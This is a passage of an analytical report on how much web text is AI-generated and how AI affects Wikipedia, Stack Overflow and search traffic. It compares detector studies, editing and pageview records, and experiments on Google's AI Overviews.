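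Two detectors from the same company can disagree about which pages to flag as AI-written. Pew ran 62,370 pages through both Open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 3.3, and the two agreed on 96% of them, mostly pages that both classified as human-written. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61. Together, these figures imply that both detectors flagged only about half of the pages that at least one flagged.

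### Why Pew found 10% and Visokay 24%

Both of these counts use Open Pangram and cover old pages as well as new ones. The gap between them is larger when the comparison is limited to English. Pew counted only English pages and found an AI share of 10%, while Visokay and colleagues put the share for English pages at 32.8%.

Detector errors explain little of the gap between the two estimates. Pew reported raw detector flags, while Visokay corrected for detector errors. But applying the correction above to Pew's .com figure only raises it from 9.35% to 11.6%, still far below Visokay's estimate of 29.5% for .com pages in all languages.

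Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of pages. Only 58% of the pages in Common Crawl have the at least 500 characters of main text that Visokay required. Pew also counted the rest, which include login screens, menus and other pages with little prose. If the same 58% applies to English pages and none of the excluded pages contain AI text, then 32.8% of the eligible pages is 19% of all English pages.

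The two teams also gave the detector different text. Visokay used software to extract the main text and discard menus and footers, while Pew used all the text on the page. A few AI-written paragraphs among long lists of links may not push a whole page over the cutoff.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that, without text extraction, their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English pages. Pew's result of 10% is below this range, although they write that the range "brackets" it. Different cutoffs may explain some of the remaining difference. Pew's cutoff flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, while Visokay's flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages they sampled from before 2022. Running both procedures on the same pages would show how much each choice matters.

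Pew's figure therefore better measures how many web pages contain noticeable AI text, and Visokay's better measures how much of the web's prose AI has written or edited. The second measure matters more for pollution, because readers look for facts in prose rather than on pages such as login screens. But Visokay's estimate is less certain than its 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% suggests, because the interval depends on how the model lets the detectors' error rates change after 2021. Visokay and colleagues assume a single change. With no change, the estimate rises to 27.7%, although that version fits the data much worse. When they let specificity drift gradually in a small pilot, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. They could not distinguish this version from their chosen one using the data.

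Binoculars, the second detector Visokay and colleagues used, gives little support to the first, Open Pangram. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a language model. It caught 73% of the AI texts in RAID but flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent web pages that Open Pangram flagged. Visokay and colleagues conclude that Binoculars works badly on web pages, but Open Pangram may instead flag too many. They checked 20,100 pages from before 2022 with a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, which flagged only two. This confirms that Open Pangram's flags on old pages were mistakes. The same check on recent pages would be more informative, though not decisive, because the same company makes both detectors.

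### A plateau in new articles and growth in existing pages

Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has barely changed since the first quarter of 2025, when it was 49.6%. The agency suggests that publishers limited their use of AI-written articles after finding that such articles do badly in search results.

The plateau could also come from detectors missing more AI text. Graphite tested this with 6,000 unedited articles generated by GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each detector missed less than 2% of them on average, although Copyleaks missed 4.9% of Gemini's. Graphite did not test articles that a person had rewritten from an AI draft. If publishers increasingly edit their AI drafts, AI use could still be rising despite the measured plateau. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) also cautions that the boundary between AI and human articles is less clear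 than Graphite's chart suggests.

The share of AI-written articles is so close to half that the choice of detector can determine whether they appear to be the majority. Graphite's earlier study, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (October 2025), used a single detector that wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT, and found that AI articles had overtaken human ones in November 2024. The new study averages three detectors and gives shares about 3.3 points lower. It found that AI articles moved ahead only in the last quarter of 2025, at 50.9%, and then fell back.

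Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of existing pages kept growing, by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 and then by 8.1 points a year up to August 2026.

These results can both be true, because the AI share of all pages lags behind the share of new pages. If website owners replace a fifth of all pages each year and AI writes half of the replacements, the AI share of all pages rises from zero to 10% after one year, 18% after two and 24% after three, while the share of new pages stays at 50%.

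Growth slows each year in this example, but Visokay found that it sped up. AI's share of new pages was still rising in 2023 and 2024, which could explain part of the speedup but doesn't seem to be enough for English. With steady turnover, growth depends on the difference between the AI share of new pages and the AI share of existing ones. Based on Graphite's and Visokay's English figures, that difference averaged about 26 points in both periods, so growth should have stayed about the same, but it rose from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year.

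AI text may still be spreading on pages other than articles, such as business websites, or owners may be rewriting their pages more often. The detector may also be flagging more human writing than before. When Visokay and colleagues allowed the detector's specificity (the share of human text it correctly labels as human) to change over time in their pilot, the model attributed the late rise to that change, and the estimated AI share fell towards the end. The acceleration is therefore much less certain than the overall rise since 2022, which appears in every count.

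### Where the AI text is

Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, a score based on how many sites link to a site and how important those sites are. In August 2026, 11.6% of eligible pages in the top tier contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom tier. The top tier includes the websites of the Internet Archive, the European Union, Harvard and the *Financial Times*. The two lowest tiers include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. Those two tiers contain 70.5% of eligible pages and account for 79% of the increase in AI text since December 2021.

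The pattern remains when every tier has the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain endings. The share is then 11.1% in the top tier and 26.7% in the bottom tier. But each page gets its site's tier, so an obscure user's page on a large platform counts as central.

The overall figure of 23.6% counts every page equally, regardless of how prominent its site is. Weighting the tiers by PageRank, which estimates how often someone following links at random would reach a page, would put the AI share between about 16% and 21%. Links are only a rough guide to what people read, and a count weighted by actual visits might be lower still. Graphite suspects that AI articles get less traffic than human-written ones, and reports from a separate study that they largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT.

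Both Pew and Visokay found much less AI text on the sites of American universities and government bodies than on commercial sites.

| Domain | Pew, flagged before ChatGPT (2021) | Pew, flagged in early 2026 | Visokay, estimate for August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.0–1.1% | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 0.8–1.0% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 0.3–0.6% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.2–0.4% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

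The two counts differ most for .edu and .gov sites. Visokay's figure is about three times Pew's for .com, but six times for .edu and more than seven times for .gov. Pew's .gov figure for early 2026 represents about five flagged pages out of 669, too few to establish a trend. Visokay's sample is much larger, but the study's main detector wrongly flagged 2.2% of old English-language .edu pages and 3.4% of old English-language .gov pages. Those error rates are large compared with the shares being estimated, so the results depend heavily on the correction for false positives.

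People use these sites to check facts, so a rise in AI-written text there would be a more useful warning than a rise on roofing contractors' sites. Researchers would need a larger sample, about 6,000 pages from each kind of domain, to estimate a flagged share of 1% to within a quarter of a point.

### Whether more AI text means worse text

Like the well-edited encyclopedia article that an LLM helped to draft, a page can add to these counts without doing any damage. Dolezal and colleagues tested for damage more directly. They turned six common fears about AI text into measurements, calculated each one for every monthly sample, and checked whether it rose or fell with that month's level of AI text. Two of the fears found support:

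- *Pages became more alike in meaning.* The correlation with the level of AI text was 0.47. AI pages were 33% more similar to one another than human pages were, on a scale where both kinds scored low (0.070 and 0.053, with 1 meaning identical).
- *Pages became more cheerful.* The correlation was 0.56, and AI pages scored about twice as high for positive sentiment.

Neither result is likely to be chance, even allowing for the six tests. Their cause is less clear. The amount of AI text rose throughout the period, so anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with it. The comparison between AI and human pages avoids that problem, but the two groups may cover different subjects. If businesses use AI mainly for promotional pages, those pages would be similar and cheerful whoever wrote them. Comparing AI and human pages on the same subject would separate the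 writer's effect from the topic's.

The study found no statistically significant change in writing style, links to other sites or repetitiveness. It also found no significant rise in false statements, although most of the Americans it surveyed believed they had increased. The correlation between the level of AI text and the share of false claims was slightly negative (−0.19), which could easily be due to chance.

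The accuracy test was too small to rule out a serious problem. An LLM picked up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 paid volunteers each looked for evidence on the claims from five pages. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* points out that this makes only about 250 pages, from a full study of roughly 10,000 addresses a month. Spread over 33 months, the 250 pages come to fewer than eight a month, or at most 38 claims.

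If 5% of claims on human pages and 10% of claims on AI pages were false, the overall share of false claims would rise from 5% to 6.75% as AI pages grew from none to 35% of the total. In a month with 38 claims, the expected number of false ones would rise from 1.9 to 2.6, but chance alone would often move the actual count by more than one. The expected correlation over the whole period would be about 0.13. With 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the test would usually have missed an error rate on AI pages twice that on human pages.

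It also counted a claim as an error only if the volunteers could show it was false, not if they found too little evidence either way. Dolezal told 404 Media, as quoted by The Decoder, that AI may be "quietly increasing the volume of unverifiable claims", which would make sources harder to check.

A better design, with about the same amount of checking, would compare claims from equal numbers of AI and human pages, matched by month and subject. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10%, researchers would need about 430 claims from each group, or somewhat more because errors tend to cluster on the same pages. The original study allowed for up to 1,250 claims. Counting unverifiable claims separately would also test Dolezal's suggestion without extra checking.

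## Records of reading and editing on Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

Usage logs measure how many people still read and maintain the sources that others rely on, which counts of AI-written pages cannot do. Wikipedia and Stack Overflow have public logs that go back well before ChatGPT. These logs show a moderate recent fall in reading on Wikipedia, no clear effect of AI on its editing, and a near-total loss of new questions on Stack Overflow.

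### Wikipedia's traffic

In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human pageviews had fallen roughly 8% from a year earlier, a decline that bot traffic had at first hidden. Around May 2025, the Foundation noticed unusually heavy traffic that looked human, most of it from Brazil. It improved its bot detection, reclassified the views from March to August, and found that much of the extra traffic in May and June came from bots built to evade detection.

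This correction may exaggerate the fall. The reclassification covered months in 2025, so the 2024 figures may still include disguised bots that the new rules would catch. If such bots made up 3% of the views counted as human in 2024, the real fall was about 5%, not 8%. Other researchers add their own filters. Pew Research Center drops any article that gets less than 5% or more than 95% of its views from mobile devices, because such a lopsided ratio suggests automated traffic. It also excludes the article on Cleopatra, whose views rose because Google's voice assistant offered the name as an example query.

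*Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), a personal essay by a former chair of the Foundation's board, gives a longer series. Henner wrote it with help from the chatbot Claude, and readers complained that its charts did not link to their data, although its appendix names the Foundation's public statistics. With 2016 set at 100, annual human pageviews across all Wikimedia projects were 99 in 2021, 94 in 2022, 98 in 2023, 97 in 2024 and 91 in 2025. Views dipped before ChatGPT came out and recovered during its first full year. Most of the fall since 2016 happened in 2025, when the Foundation also changed how it counts bots.

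Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic, reports a much larger fall, with visits to Wikipedia down 23% from 2022 to 2025. According to Henner, this figure compares March 2022, with 165 million visits a day, to March 2025, with 128 million. March 2022 was the first full month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which may have raised the starting point. Similarweb also counts visits, each of which can include several pageviews. If its figure and the Foundation's are both right, the average visit in 2025 included about 25% more pageviews than in 2022. That could happen if AI answers mostly replaced quick visits to a single page. But errors in Similarweb's estimates, or bots that the Foundation still counts as people, would produce the same gap.

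The Wikimedia Foundation has since treated the decline as permanent but has not given a new estimate of its size. In its April 2026 draft plan for 2026–27, the Foundation called the loss of traffic from Google "structural" and noted that nearly 90% of visitors had historically arrived through Google's search engine. One of the plan's targets is to keep the drop in pageviews from Google below 10% by the end of December, according to Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, The Signpost (2026).

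### AI answers or a generational shift

The Foundation blamed both AI answers and young people's preference for social video. Henner emphasizes the second cause, arguing that young people scroll through feeds instead of searching and that the encyclopedia article is losing its appeal as a format. In Henner's view, AI is speeding up the decline but did not start it. As evidence, Henner cites an 83% increase in the number of internet users between 2016 and 2025, while Wikimedia's pageviews fell by 9%.

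One reader replied that many of the new users live in places Wikipedia has served poorly or not at all, which weakens that comparison. China blocks Wikipedia, so 200 million new internet users there would lower the share of internet users who read it, even if no existing reader left. A fall in that share within countries where people already used Wikipedia would be better evidence of a change in habits.

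Comparing losses by subject is another way to tell the explanations apart. Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, sampled 5,000 articles from a list of important topics that editors maintain, and compared their views in 2016–2019 with the year to March 2026. Across eight languages, views fell by 26%. Mathematics, the physical sciences and technology lost between 43% and 85% of their views, while biographies and geography lost less than 10% in half of the languages. The ranking of subjects was almost the same in every language.

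Chatbots explain mathematics and physics well, so this looks like a dose-response relationship. However, students also read those articles for homework, so the same subjects would lose readers if young people were leaving for video. The declines Villa reports across languages don't neatly match exposure to AI either. English Wikipedia lost least, at 15%, although English speakers took up chatbots early and in large numbers. Spanish and Portuguese lost most. Villa suspects that LLMs are the largest factor but also names social media, apps and changes in search rankings.

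Villa's baseline ends three years before ChatGPT, so the comparison includes any changes that were already under way. *Wikipedia pageviews*, an analysis of English desktop traffic between 2012 and 2018, found that views of some supposedly timeless kinds of page had already fallen by up to 75–80%. It attributed between 10 and 40 percentage points of the desktop decline to readers switching to phones, and between 5 and 20 to the treatment of bots. Wikipedia also keeps adding articles, which divides readers among more pages. This helps explain how a fixed list of articles could lose 26% of its views while total pageviews fell by only 9%.

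On English Wikipedia, the most recently edited tenth of articles lost about 7% of their views, while the tenth that had gone longest without a substantive edit lost 34%. On Japanese Wikipedia, the two groups differed by one percentage point. Stale articles may rank lower in search results, or editors may neglect subjects that readers have stopped looking up.

The timing of the most recent fall fits AI better than it fits a generational change. A generational change should work gradually, but total pageviews fell by only 3% in the eight years to 2024 and then by 6% in one year. Some of that 6% may reflect the new bot rules. AI answers in search are at least one cause, since *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports an estimate that Google's AI Overviews cut search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%, a measure that Google disputes. Henner's explanation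 and the switch to phones are more plausible causes of the losses before 2022 than chatbots are.

### Articles that ChatGPT could replace

In an early study of Wikipedia as a whole up to January 2024, Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024) found no significant fall in activity after ChatGPT's release. An average over the whole site can hide losses on some articles, so *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* compared articles that ChatGPT could replace with articles it could not.

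The researchers took 2,206 popular English articles created since January 2020 and asked GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to write an encyclopedia entry under each title. They scored how close each entry was in meaning to the real article, and labeled articles above the median "similar" and the rest "dissimilar". They compared monthly views and edits in the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after.

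After ChatGPT's release, similar articles received about 29,000 fewer views a month during their first six months than the dissimilar articles' trend would predict (95% interval roughly 15,500 to 42,500 fewer). The estimate for edits was 6.9 fewer a month, with an interval from 14.2 fewer to 0.4 more, so editing could have been unaffected or could have fallen by twice the estimate.

Views of the similar articles hardly changed in absolute terms, and the gap opened mainly because views of the dissimilar ones rose. Attributing the gap to ChatGPT therefore requires assuming that views of the similar articles would also have risen without it. That assumption may not hold, because GPT-3.5 was trained on text up to September 2021 and would do worst on articles about later events, which are also the articles most likely to surge in views with the news. Views of the two groups moved together before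 the release, which supports the comparison, but a busy year for news could still have made them diverge.

*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tracked views by subject up to the start of 2025 and found a slight decline in some scientific categories in the second half of 2024. Views of Featured Articles, which editors have judged Wikipedia's best, also fell from 2024 in German, French and Spanish, most sharply in Spanish. Huang and colleagues did not compare these articles with an unexposed group and say the connection to LLMs needs more investigation.

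In both these results and Villa's figures, the losses fall mainly on explanatory material, the kind a chatbot can reproduce. They became visible in total views in 2024 or later, more than a year after ChatGPT's release. None of this evidence shows that AI has reduced editing. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* suggests that contributors may react more slowly than readers, since many edit for reasons other than the size of their audience.

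### Editing since 2007

Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) analysed the longest record of editing, which covers English Wikipedia from January 2001 to July 2025. They separated edits to articles from edits to the pages where volunteers coordinate. These include article talk pages, messages between editors, and "governance" pages, which hold policies and guidelines and have their own discussion pages.

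Editing activity on Wikipedia peaked around 2007. By one set of figures, article edits have since fallen by 55% and the number of people who edit articles each month by 69%. Edits to governance pages fell by 68%, and edits to the discussions about them by 78%. In most areas, the most active 1% of editors now do a larger share of the work. Because the decline began about 15 years before ChatGPT, the low number of editors today is evidence of an AI effect only if the decline became steeper after 2022.

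Reeves and colleagues tested for this with difference-in-differences, using article editing as the comparison group. Relative to article edits, edits to governance pages fell 22% after ChatGPT's release, edits to governance discussions fell 25%, and edits to article talk pages rose about 11%. The researchers found no lasting change in the trend of edits to any kind of coordination page.

The design cannot detect a fall in article editing, because it measures everything else against article editing. If article edits change by a fraction *a* and governance edits by a fraction *g*, the study estimates (1 + *g*)/(1 + *a*) − 1. Very different histories give the same answer:

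| Change in article edits | Change in governance edits | Estimated effect on governance |
|---|---|---|
| None | −22% | −22% |
| −10% | −30% | −22% |
| −50% | −61% | −22% |
| −50% | −50% | None |

In the last row, ChatGPT has halved all work on the encyclopedia, but the method detects no effect. Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents them from commenting on article edits. A better comparison group would be editing that chatbots affect less, such as the winter records in the earlier garden encyclopedia example.

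Even the 22% drop is doubtful evidence that ChatGPT had an effect. Reeves and colleagues' published equation for it gives every kind of page the same underlying trend, but their figures show that governance work had been shrinking faster than article editing for years. Unless the study's additional controls account for that difference, the model will count part of the long divergence as a sudden drop. If governance edits had always fallen 4% a year faster than article edits, with no break in 2022, comparing the average for the ten years before ChatGPT with the average for the two and a half years after it would still show a relative drop of about 22%. The separate test for a change in trend doesn't have this flaw, and it found no change in editing.

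### AI-written articles and the work of removing them

Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) estimated in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* that about 5% of new articles contained AI text. They ran two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, on 2,909 English articles created in August 2024, setting each to flag no more than 1% of articles from before March 2022. GPTZero flagged 5.4% of the new articles, so they subtracted the 1% and put the AI share at no less than 4.4%.

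The overlap between the detectors gives a rough estimate of how many AI articles they missed. GPTZero flagged 156 articles and Binoculars flagged 96. If about 29 of each detector's flags were false positives, 127 and 67 correct flags remain. Both detectors flagged 45 of the same articles, so GPTZero found about two thirds of the AI articles that Binoculars found. If it found two thirds of all AI articles, there were about 190, or 6.5% of the sample. The true number is probably higher, because each detector is more likely to miss an AI article that the other missed.

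Brooks and colleagues also found that flagged articles had about a third fewer footnotes per sentence than new articles in general, and far fewer links to other articles. Of the 45 articles that both detectors flagged, eight advertised something, such as a winery or a house for sale, and eight pushed a view on a divisive political subject. Others were well organised and well sourced, and their writers seemed to know the field. Most of the 45 already carried a warning from a moderator or a bot, which suggests that Wikipedia's checks were still working in 2024.

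Huang and colleagues estimated AI's influence on existing Wikipedia articles as well as new ones. They asked an LLM to revise Featured Articles, noted which words became more common, and looked for the same shift in Wikipedia's text between 2018 and January 2025. Their estimate was about 1% in some subjects, though it varied with the words they tracked. New articles alone are unlikely to account for that. English Wikipedia grows by less than 3% a year, so if 5% of new articles were AI-written in both 2023 and 2024, they would make up less than 0.3% of the total. If the 1% is right, most of the influence came through edits to existing articles, or through people who have started to write like chatbots.

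Wikipedia editors who suspect that an LLM wrote part of a page can add a tag that displays a warning. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) reports that editors added 11,882 of these tags between October 2024 and September 2026, about 190 a month up to November 2025 and about 920 a month afterwards.

The nearly fivefold rise in tags does not mean that five times as much AI text arrived. Three editors placed 70% of the tags that Morgenstern and colleagues could trace to an editor, while the other 794 editors placed about four each on average. The count would fall sharply if those three stopped tagging. Tagging habits also changed around December 2025. About 65% of tags have come with a written reason since then, up from 2% before. The reasons have since become shorter, and a growing share just point to a community noticeboard without citing anything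 in the text. Editors may be overworked, or the community may have settled on a shorthand. The tags may also be wrong, since untrained readers do little better than chance at recognising AI text in controlled tests.

Wikipedia's rules have tightened in the meantime. Deleting an article usually involves a discussion of at least a week. Since August 2025, administrators on English Wikipedia have been able to immediately delete LLM-generated pages that nobody has reviewed, if the pages contain obvious signs such as a chatbot's reply to its user or references to works that do not exist. In March 2026, after long and sometimes heated discussions, editors decided to block LLM-written content more generally. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) notes that some narrow uses remain acceptable and that German Wikipedia has considered a complete ban.

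These rules protect the encyclopedia but make the indicators harder to interpret. Faster deletion removes the worst articles before researchers can sample them, so the measured AI share of new articles may fall even as submissions rise. A ban gives contributors a reason to hide their use of AI. It also encourages editors to tag pages they would once have quietly repaired, because what was a matter of style is now a breach of policy. Researchers who want to measure submissions should therefore include deleted pages and run the same detector on a random sample each month.

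The number of bad pages is only a partial measure of the burden on reviewers. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* reports that LLMs made complex Wikipedia tasks easier to attempt but left editors to evaluate and verify the results. Experienced editors could use their knowledge of Wikipedia's norms to do this, while newcomers often had to make the same judgements before they had learned how. A tool that helps people start editing can therefore also add to the work of those who check their edits.

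### Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow has lost contributions far faster than Wikipedia. Its public database, which leaves out deleted questions, shows about 200,000 new questions a month at the peak in 2014, a little over 100,000 in November 2022, and fewer than 4,000 in December 2025.

Stack Overflow was already in decline before ChatGPT. Programmers could find answers to many common questions in its archive, moderators closed duplicates, and newcomers complained of a hostile reception. But the number of questions had taken more than eight years to halve. Even if it had halved every two years from November 2022, the site would have received about 35,000 questions in December 2025, roughly nine times the actual number.

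The strongest evidence that ChatGPT caused the break is Stack Overflow's 25% fall within six months relative to counterpart sites in Russia and China. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs made that estimate in work first published in 2023 as *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* They also compared Stack Overflow with forums for mathematics, a subject that ChatGPT handled badly at the time.

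In *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) estimated that ChatGPT had cut daily visits to Stack Overflow by about 12% by March 2023. The number of questions fell most on topics that ChatGPT handled best. Programming communities on Reddit showed no decline over the same period. The researchers suggest that social ties protected the Reddit communities, because people go there for company as well as answers.

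The loss of questions would do little harm if they were mostly trivial or duplicates. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the quality of posts, as measured by users' votes, after ChatGPT's release. If only easy, low-value questions had disappeared, the average score should have risen. They also found that posts by experienced and inexperienced users fell by similar amounts, whereas Burtch and colleagues found the decline concentrated among people with newer accounts. Both results can be true, because a person can open an account years before posting much, but they leave it unclear whether the site first lost its established users or its newer ones.

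Both studies end in 2023, when most of the questions were still arriving. Since then, the number has fallen so far that the site must have lost valuable questions too. Even if only one question in ten was worth keeping in 2022, that was more than 10,000 a month, and by December 2025 the site received fewer than 4,000 of any kind. Programmers may still get their answers from chatbots, but those answers stay in private conversations, where nobody else can correct them and others with the same problem can't find them. This matters most for new software, because the archive has no old answers about it.

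Stack Overflow's volunteers also had to check AI-written text before Wikipedia's did. Within a week of ChatGPT's release, the site banned answers written with it because so many looked right but were wrong. In June 2023, many moderators went on strike after the company told them to stop removing most posts they merely suspected were written by AI. The number of questions fell throughout this period, so a site can lose contributions and run short of capacity to check them at the same time.

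The contrast with Wikipedia probably comes from who contributes and why. People add to Stack Overflow's archive by asking questions when they need answers, so when they ask a chatbot instead, the archive loses those questions. Wikipedia's editors mostly write about things they already know, so a chatbot can draw away their readers without directly removing their reason to write.

### Which series moves first

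On Stack Overflow, visits and questions fell within the same few months, so neither gave much warning of the other. Wikipedia should offer more notice if Wagner and Jiang are right that a loss of readers leads to a loss of new editors. Henner's figures for all Wikimedia projects allow a rough check:

| | 2016 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pageviews a year | 194 billion | 192 billion | 177 billion |
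| New accounts a month | 317,000 | 286,000 | 202,000 |
| Edits a month | 15.6 million | 21.6 million | 21.4 million |

New accounts fell by 10% between 2016 and 2021, while pageviews fell by only 1%. From 2021 to 2025, new accounts fell by 29% and pageviews by 8%. A loss of readers can't be the main reason for the fall in new accounts, which started earlier and went much further. Growing phone use may be part of the reason, because editing is harder on a phone. Phones' share of English Wikipedia's traffic rose from 62% to 74% between 2016 and 2025. If a mobile view led to a fifth as many new accounts as a desktop view, that shift would cut registrations by about 19%.

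Edit counts are even less useful as an early warning. Total edits rose by 37% while recruitment of new editors fell by 36%. Some of the increase may come from Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, where people use semi-automated tools and a single change often counts as several edits. Established editors can also make up for a shortage of newcomers for years, as Reeves and colleagues found on English Wikipedia. The number of active editors is a better measure than the number of edits, but it responds slowly.

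Pageviews react to AI fastest, but a fall in them is a poor guide to future damage. The Wikimedia Foundation estimates in its draft plan that Wikipedia has about 1.5 billion readers a month and 273,000 editors, or one editor for every 5,500 readers. If the readers who leave only wanted a single date or definition, they may include few future editors. New accounts are more closely tied to the loss of editors, though many people who register never edit. The most useful early indicator would be the number of newcomers still editing a few months after joining, broken down by subject. If AI is driving newcomers away, that number should fall most in the subjects that chatbots handle well.

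The queue of unreviewed work is the best candidate for an indicator of pollution. Search engines can't index a new article on English Wikipedia until a volunteer has reviewed it or 90 days have passed. If more articles reached day 90 without a review, that would show that checking is falling behind just as those articles become easy for the public to find. German Wikipedia has a similar queue for edits, which hides most changes by new contributors from ordinary readers until an experienced editor approves them. Both queues also grow when reviewers leave for reasons unrelated to AI, and shrink when volunteers organise a drive to clear them, so new items and completed reviews need to be counted separately.

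## Experiments on AI search summaries and visits to websites

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its ordinary search results, allow a cleaner test of AI's effect on websites than traffic logs, which rarely show why a site lost readers. Google shows Overviews on only some searches, launched them in some countries first, and keeps certain pages out of them, so researchers can compare what happens with and without them. Overviews cut clicks to outside websites by about 40% on the searches where they appear. English Wikipedia lost only around 5% of its search visits, and discussion on Reddit seems to have grown.

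### Hiding AI Overviews at random

In March 2025, Pew Research Center tracked almost 70,000 Google searches by 900 US adults. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*, participants clicked an ordinary result on 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of searches without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of searches with a summary and 16% of those without. But Google chooses which searches get a summary, and if it mostly picks simple questions that would have led to few clicks anyway, this comparison overstates the summaries' effect. Google said that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reports.

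Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning who saw the summaries. In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. All used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only desktop browser, and installed an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. For 374 people, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google's normal pages. The remaining 295 went to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style version of search.

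The table compares the first two groups. An organic click is a click on an unpaid link to another website, and a zero-click search is one after which the user visits no website. The first two rows come from the June 2026 revision of the paper, and the last two come from the April draft. The main results of the two versions were almost the same.

| Searches | Measure | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
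|---|---|---|---|
| Those that trigger an Overview | Organic clicks per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Those that trigger an Overview | Zero-click searches | 73% | 54% |
| Those that don't | Organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| All | Organic clicks per search | 0.52 | 0.64 |

In the revised results, Agarwal and Sen found that Overviews cut organic clicks by 39.8% and raised zero-click searches by 34.5%. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that don't trigger an Overview, where the extension changed nothing, so they probably had similar habits to begin with. Only about 41% of searches triggered an Overview, so the loss of organic clicks across all searches was smaller, about 19%.

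The experiment also helps to settle the dispute over Pew's data. In the April draft, people who saw normal pages made 40% fewer clicks on searches with an Overview than on searches without one, which is the same kind of comparison that Pew made. The randomised estimate from the same data was 38%, so Google's choice of which searches show an Overview made little difference in this sample. Overviews therefore probably caused most of the gap that Pew found.

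Nearly all of the loss came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 87% of them. Overviews further down had no measurable effect, although Google may place them there for different kinds of searches. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks. Clicks clearly fell on searches for information, which made up 71% of the total, but the estimates for people trying to reach a particular website or buy something were too imprecise to show whether they clicked less. Links inside the Overviews received only about 8% of all clicks.

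People who saw Overviews were no happier with Google. Both groups rated their overall satisfaction at about 4 out of 5 and gave similar ratings for the quality of information and the ease of finding it. More than 95% had noticed no change to their search pages or were unsure. People who don't miss a feature for two weeks probably don't value it much, but the survey asked about Google as a whole, and most searches wouldn't have shown an Overview anyway. It also didn't measure time saved or whether people got correct answers. Wang, Gleason and colleagues ran a second experiment, cited in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), and also found fewer referrals to publishers and no better user experience.

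Agarwal and Sen's two-week experiment may have been too short to show how habits change. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study by Padilla, Lam and colleagues of 2,041 Americans who started using chatbots in the first year after ChatGPT's release. Their use of search engines stayed the same for about five months, then fell by 21.7%. By January 2026, Agarwal and Sen's participants had been seeing Overviews for more than a year and a half, so people who had never seen one might click through to websites more than those who had just lost them. The experiment also left out phones and couldn't count questions that people had already stopped asking Google.

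### English Wikipedia compared with German and French

A website's total loss of visitors can differ from the 40% loss on affected searches. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimated the total loss for English Wikipedia with difference-in-differences. Google gave Overviews to all US users in May 2024. Many Americans read the English edition, but few read the German or French ones, so the researchers compared English articles with the German and French articles on the same subjects.

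The latest version of their paper counts monthly visits directly from search engines through the end of 2024. After the launch, English articles lost 5.45% of these visits relative to the German versions and 4.82% relative to the French. The average of the two is a loss of about 100 million visits a month, out of the roughly 1.95 billion the articles would otherwise have received.

The comparison can't control for causes specific to English. If English speakers took up chatbots faster in 2024, the estimate includes some of that effect. The US election in November probably pushed the estimate the other way by bringing extra readers to English articles.

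### How a 15% loss became a 5% loss

In their February 2026 draft, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan had put the loss at about 15% of daily traffic. They counted all page views, including those from readers who didn't arrive through a search engine. They compared 52,262 English articles with their versions in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. Their data ended in August 2024, just before Overviews reached the main countries where people speak those languages.

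The new data and languages matter, but another change probably matters more. The draft's main model compared losses in numbers of views, and the latest version compares them in percentages. The draft's own averages show how much depends on this choice:

| Average daily views per article | Before March 22, 2024 | After | Change | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −242 | −16.6% |
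| The four other languages | 153 | 133 | −21 | −13.5% |

The draft's model assumed that, without Overviews, an English article would have lost the same number of views as an article in the other languages, about 21 a day. It attributed the rest of the English decline, about 220 views a day or 15% of the English average, to Overviews. But the English articles started with almost ten times as many views. If they had fallen by the same percentage as the others, they would have averaged 1,261 views a day. The actual average was only about 3.5% lower.

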